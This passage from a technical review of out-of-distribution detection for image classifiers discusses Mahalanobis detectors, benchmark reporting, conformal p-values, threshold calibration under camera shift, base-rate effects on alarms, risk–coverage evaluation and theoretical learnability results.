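| Detector | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Mean | Lowest |
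|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 99% | 99% | 60% | 89.25% | 60% |
| Second | 90% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 88.75% | 85% |

The first detector has the higher mean but performs close to chance on the fourth set. Someone who expects inputs like those in the fourth set should choose the second detector.

The order of the means also depends on which datasets the benchmark includes. If it had two sets like the fourth instead of one, the means would be 83.4% and 88%, and the second detector would be well ahead. Nobody has worked out how many datasets of each kind a benchmark should have, so a half-point lead in the mean is weak evidence that one detector is better.

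Merging all the test sets into one lets the largest set dominate the result. SSB-Hard has 49,000 images and NINCO has 5,879, so SSB-Hard would supply 89% of a merged near-OOD set for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues instead give each dataset equal weight.

An average over a single dataset can also hide large differences between classes. The best combination in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests, a Mahalanobis detector on a ViT, had a mean FPR95 of 27.5% over NINCO's 64 classes. But it accepted as in-distribution 91% of the cat-faced spiders, 73% of the chicken quesadillas and nearly all the Galápagos fur seals. On the same kind of network, scoring by the largest logit gave a much better mean than the softmax baseline, but almost all of the gain came from easy classes.

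### What a fair report states

A fair report gives the exact version of each test set and states whether anyone has checked its images for ID objects. It also lists all the data used to choose layers, weights and other settings, including any OOD data used for training. It shows the results for each dataset next to the average and makes the worst one easy to find. Bitterwolf and colleagues also recommend publishing results for each OOD class, so that readers can look up the kinds of input they expect to meet.

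Kamoi and Kobayashi used SVHN to tune the detector for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC was 97.1% on other SVHN images, 71.9% on TinyImageNet and 68.8% on LSUN. Tuning the detector separately for each test set gives an average AUROC of 97.5% on the same three datasets.

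## Setting a threshold and judging reliability in use

Researchers can compare detectors by AUROC without choosing a threshold, but a system in use has to accept or reject each input. Its developer needs a threshold and an estimate of the errors it will cause.

### Thresholds from theory and from held-out images

If the embeddings of each class followed a Gaussian exactly, the squared Mahalanobis distance from an embedding to its own class mean would follow a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. The developer could then look up a percentile of this distribution to use as the threshold. For $d=1{,}024$, the 95th percentile is about 1,100.

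This cut-off can fail badly when the embeddings are not Gaussian or the classes do not share a covariance, as with SwinV2-B. In the earlier example of two equally common classes with embedding lengths around 10 and 30, the average scores were 205 and 1,843. A cut-off of 1,100 would accept nearly every image of the first class and reject nearly every image of the second, so the false-alarm rate would be about 50% instead of 5%.

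A safer method is to measure the scores of held-out ID images, which were not used to train the network or to fit the means and covariance, and set the threshold so that 95% of them pass. The overall false-alarm rate is then 5% whatever the shape of the distribution, but it can differ between classes. In the two-class example, the threshold is about 1,950, and the detector rejects 10% of the long class and none of the short one. A separate threshold for each predicted class would even this out, though each would depend on fewer held-out images.

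### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied a more exact version of the held-out threshold. It uses the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of $n$ held-out ID images, called the calibration set. The conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If nine calibration images score 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12, a new image that scores 10 has one calibration score at least as high, so its p-value is $(1+1)/(9+1)=0.2$. An image that scores 500 gets a p-value of 0.1, the lowest possible with nine calibration images. A developer who wants to flag inputs with a p-value of at most 0.05 needs at least 19 calibration images.

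If the new input is ID, then for any level $t$

$$P\big(p(x)\le t\big)\le t$$

The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. With 999 calibration images, flagging at 0.05 means flagging inputs that score above the 50th-highest calibration score, and a new ID input has a 5% chance of scoring that high. The guarantee holds even if the embeddings are not Gaussian and the network performs poorly.

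But the guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that scored images at random would satisfy it while catching only 5% of OOD inputs.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A developer has only one, and the false-alarm rate it gives may be higher or lower. For scores without ties, the standard deviation of that rate is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration images and 0.7 with 999. Bates and colleagues therefore constructed more cautious p-values. With a probability chosen in advance, such as 90%, the developer's calibration set gives a false-alarm rate of at most $t$ for all levels $t$ at once. With these p-values, the detector generally catches fewer OOD inputs.

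Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, can give too many false alarms when used to test whether a batch contains any OOD input. It assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration scores. Bates and colleagues proved that, for large samples, a nominal 5% test gives false alarms 20.5% of the time when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set.

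### When the camera changes

A new camera breaks exchangeability even if it photographs the same kinds of object. With 1,024-dimensional Gaussian embeddings, a threshold of 1,100 gives 5% false alarms. If the new camera raises the variance in every direction by 10%, the average score of familiar images rises from 1,024 to 1,126, and the false-alarm rate increases to about 70%.

A new camera that lowers the variance of embeddings is more dangerous than one that raises it. With the old camera, the detector would catch about 70% of OOD inputs whose variance is 10% higher than that of familiar images. If the new camera lowers the variance of all embeddings by 10%, the detector would catch only about 3% of them. False alarms would also almost disappear, so a developer who monitors only the number of alarms might conclude that the detector had improved.

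Recalibrating on images from the new camera restores the false-alarm rate, provided that someone notices the change and can collect images known to be ID. *ConfHit* (2026), which applies conformal methods to generated designs, points to versions of the p-value that handle covariate shift by reweighting the calibration data, which requires an estimate of how the inputs have changed. Neither recalibrating nor reweighting restores the catch rate if the embeddings from the new camera no longer separate familiar and unfamiliar objects.

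### Deliberately altered inputs

Lee and colleagues claimed in 2018 that their detector could also recognise adversarial inputs. They altered test images with four published attacks: FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW. The detector was the full version, with several layers and a change to the input image. They fitted its layer weights either on examples of the attack under test or on FGSM alone, the simplest of the four. They compared it with LID, which detects adversarial images by the local intrinsic dimension of their embeddings. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

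| Attack | LID, tuned on the same attack | Mahalanobis, tuned on the same attack | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 96.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 88.5% | 91.6% | 78.1% |
| CW | 82.2% | 95.8% | 93.9% |

The detector transferred well from FGSM to BIM and CW but lost more than 13 points on DeepFool. Good results on a fixed set of attacks do not show that a detector is robust to an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

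### Most alarms can be false

Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector flags 80% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag 80 of the 100 OOD inputs and 4,995 of the 99,900 ID inputs. Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged inputs, or about 1.6%, would be OOD.

For a base rate $\pi$, a catch rate $r$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

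The same detector looks very different at other base rates:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 64.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 13.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |

Catching more OOD inputs would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector caught all 100, that share would be only 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be real at the original catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%. FPR95 is a poor guide to performance at such a strict threshold because it is measured at a threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs.

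Whether 1.6% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Having 63 alarms for each real one may be fine if an alarm only sends an image to a second, slower model, but it is not fine if an alarm stops a vehicle.

Bates and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. Given the p-values of $m$ inputs, the procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. They prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$ on average, even though the p-values share a calibration set.

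The procedure doesn't make rare inputs easier to find. With 1,000 inputs and $q=10\%$, flagging a single input requires a p-value of at most 0.0001. The developer needs at least 9,999 calibration images, and the input must score higher than all of them. Otherwise the procedure may flag nothing, which satisfies the guarantee but misses the OOD input.

### Judging a score by the classifier's errors

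A developer who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers can judge a score by how well it predicts the classifier's errors, as Jaeger and colleagues propose. In their example, a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears may correctly label an ape of an unfamiliar breed and mislabel an ordinary photograph of a bear. A detector can do well on a test based on OOD labels by rejecting the first image and accepting the second.

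They also object that tests of OOD detection almost always use new classes, though many real errors come from familiar classes in new conditions, such as scans from another hospital. Adding a detector can also change how the classifier trains. The new classifier may make more errors that are easy to spot, which makes the detector look better at finding errors while the whole system gets worse.

The proposed measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). Risk is the error rate on accepted inputs, and coverage is the share of inputs accepted. AURC averages the risk over all thresholds, so a lower value is better.

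In a four-image example, the detector accepts images in order of score, lowest first, and the classifier gets only the third one wrong. The risks after one, two, three and four images are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 14.6%. If the wrong answer had the highest score instead, the average would be 6.25%. The average is above zero even with this perfect ranking because the classifier still makes an error. A lower AURC can therefore come from a more accurate classifier as well as from a better ranking.

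Jaeger and colleagues trained convolutional networks and pretrained Vision Transformers on six datasets, including animal photographs, tissue scans, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared softmax confidence, the largest logit, scores from repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off, several learned confidence scores, and the Mahalanobis score on the Vision Transformer. They tested these scores on ordinary images, 15 kinds of image corruption, new variants of known classes, and new classes. In the tests with new classes, they counted every unfamiliar image as an error and removed the classifier's mistakes on familiar images so that these would not obscure the result.

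Some of the AURCs for the Vision Transformer were:

| Training data | Test | Softmax baseline | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Tissue scans | Scans from another hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| SVHN | Digits left out of training | 14.7% | 12.4% |

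The softmax baseline did better than the Mahalanobis score in all twelve tests without new classes, but the Mahalanobis score did better in most tests with them. The values are comparable only within a row because they depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. The training procedure also wasn't the same for every score, so part of a gap between scores may come from the classifier.

ConfidNet, which trains an extra part of the network to estimate the probability of the correct class, shows why the classifier's accuracy matters. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it ranked its classifier's errors better than a softmax baseline with repeated predictions ranked its own. But the repeated predictions also made the baseline's classifier more accurate, and the baseline had the better AURC on ordinary images from both datasets.

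The study also found a numerical problem that may affect many comparisons with the softmax baseline. Confident networks produce probabilities so close to one that a computer rounds them to exactly one, so they can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10 with a Vision Transformer, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the softmax baseline's AUROC for finding errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. Published results for the baseline on Vision Transformers may therefore be too low if they used the usual 32-bit numbers.

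### The "wrong questions" critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that a classifier trained only on ID classes is the wrong tool for finding OOD inputs. They point out that neither an input's distance from the training embeddings nor the classifier's uncertainty about its label is the probability that the input comes from another distribution.

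In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified those three classes with 95% accuracy. Dogs were the OOD class. The training task had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and its embeddings of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 53.7%.

They then estimated how much of the error on ImageNet comes from such overlap. For each of several networks, they trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD embeddings to separate the two, and called its remaining error irreducible. Even for the largest DINOv2 network, this error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

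"Irreducible" is too strong, because the experiment shows only that linear separation is incomplete, and another kind of score might do better. A linear classifier uses only a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, while the Mahalanobis score also uses squares. In the earlier example, where OOD embeddings have 10% more variance in every direction, the Mahalanobis score detects them well, but a linear classifier could do no better than guess.

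The evidence on choosing directions is more convincing. Li and colleagues computed principal components, the directions of largest variance, from ID and OOD embeddings together. They tried keeping four different numbers of components, and the best of the four raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best directions depended on the OOD data. With a small Vision Transformer, the components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist.

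Softmax confidence, by contrast, fails because it can be low on images that are plainly ID. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so no single label should get high confidence. The uncertainty scores that Li and colleagues tested separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Some of their examples are weaker than others. They report that confidence scores cannot separate ImageNet from the "striped" images in Textures, but that category includes zebras, which are in-distribution. They also count it as a failure when a language model trained on one dataset of sentence pairs accepts pairs from another, SNLI. Both datasets use the same three labels, so accepting the SNLI pairs may be correct.

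A better model of the ID data does not necessarily give the best OOD score, because the best score can depend on where the OOD inputs are. Suppose that ID inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs come from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring each number by its squared distance from the true ID mean gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Scoring by the number itself gives 92.1%, because OOD inputs tend to be larger. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the second AUROC would drop to 7.9%, while the first would stay at 85.5%.

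The same thing happened with ImageNet embeddings from a ResNet-50. As Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, the model fit the ID data less and less well, but detection kept improving. This agrees with the benchmarks on which the Euclidean distance beat the Mahalanobis distance, though the Mahalanobis score is known to do poorly on this network.

They also tested several proposed remedies. One was to add an "anything else" class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else, flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Another was outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a set of OOD images. It improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than ten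 points. They argue that for images from a new camera or hospital, a classifier that still gives the right answer is often more useful than an OOD warning.

The critique shows that training a classifier does not guarantee that it can detect new classes. Detection may still be useful in practice, since embeddings from broad pretraining often contain far more information than the classification task needs. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, but they found that the remaining errors shrink slowly as networks grow.

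### When detection is learnable

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) examines when an algorithm trained only on ID data can succeed. Roughly, detection is learnable for a collection of ID and OOD distribution pairs if a single algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best available rule for every pair.

When ID and OOD inputs overlap, it can be impossible to choose a good detection rule from ID data alone. In a simple example, ID inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and OOD inputs, which make up half of all inputs, are spread evenly either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2. A developer who knew which range the OOD inputs came from would do best to flag everything in it, and would be wrong 25% of the time. But the training data contain only ID inputs, so they look the same in both cases. Averaged over the two cases, any rule is wrong 50%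 of the time, however much ID data the developer collects.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the results to AUROC, for which detection can also be unlearnable. Both papers give conditions under which detection is learnable. In the later paper, the researchers conclude that detection is learnable for images whose classes and styles clearly differ from those of the ID data, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

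OOD detection may be unlearnable even if ID and OOD inputs never overlap, because OOD inputs can lie arbitrarily close to ID ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection is learnable if every OOD input is more than a distance $\tau$ from every possible ID input. A detector can then accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. This detector never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the ID region.

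This is encouraging for distance-based detectors, but the developer has to know $\tau$, and the number of examples needed to fill a region can grow exponentially with the dimension. The gap also has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Dogs and cats may be far apart as images but still have overlapping embeddings, as in the three-class experiment.

### The case for a separate task

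The strongest reason to keep OOD detection separate from error detection is that the two require different responses, and a score that only predicts errors doesn't distinguish between them. When a classifier is unsure whether a photograph shows a cup or a mug, a person can pick one of the existing labels. But if a scan shows a disease that has no label, someone has to add a class and collect examples.

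Some systems have no classifier, so there are no classification errors to count. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an outlier label can be the right target in such cases, for example when a factory looks for defects without having defined the possible kinds. Even when there is a classifier, counting its errors in use requires correct labels, which may arrive late or never.

Lee and colleagues showed what a system could do with new classes once it has found them. They added each class by computing its mean and covariance $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$ and updating the shared covariance of the existing $C$ classes:

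$$\Sigma\leftarrow\frac{C}{C+1}\,\Sigma+\frac{1}{C+1}\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}$$

The network needed no retraining to add new classes. The experiment started with half of the CIFAR-100 classes, added the other half, and measured the area under a curve that plots accuracy on the old classes against accuracy on the new ones. Classifying by the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance gave an area of 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for a softmax classifier with a retrained final layer. The new classes came with correct labels, so the experiment did not test whether the detector would have found those images by itself.
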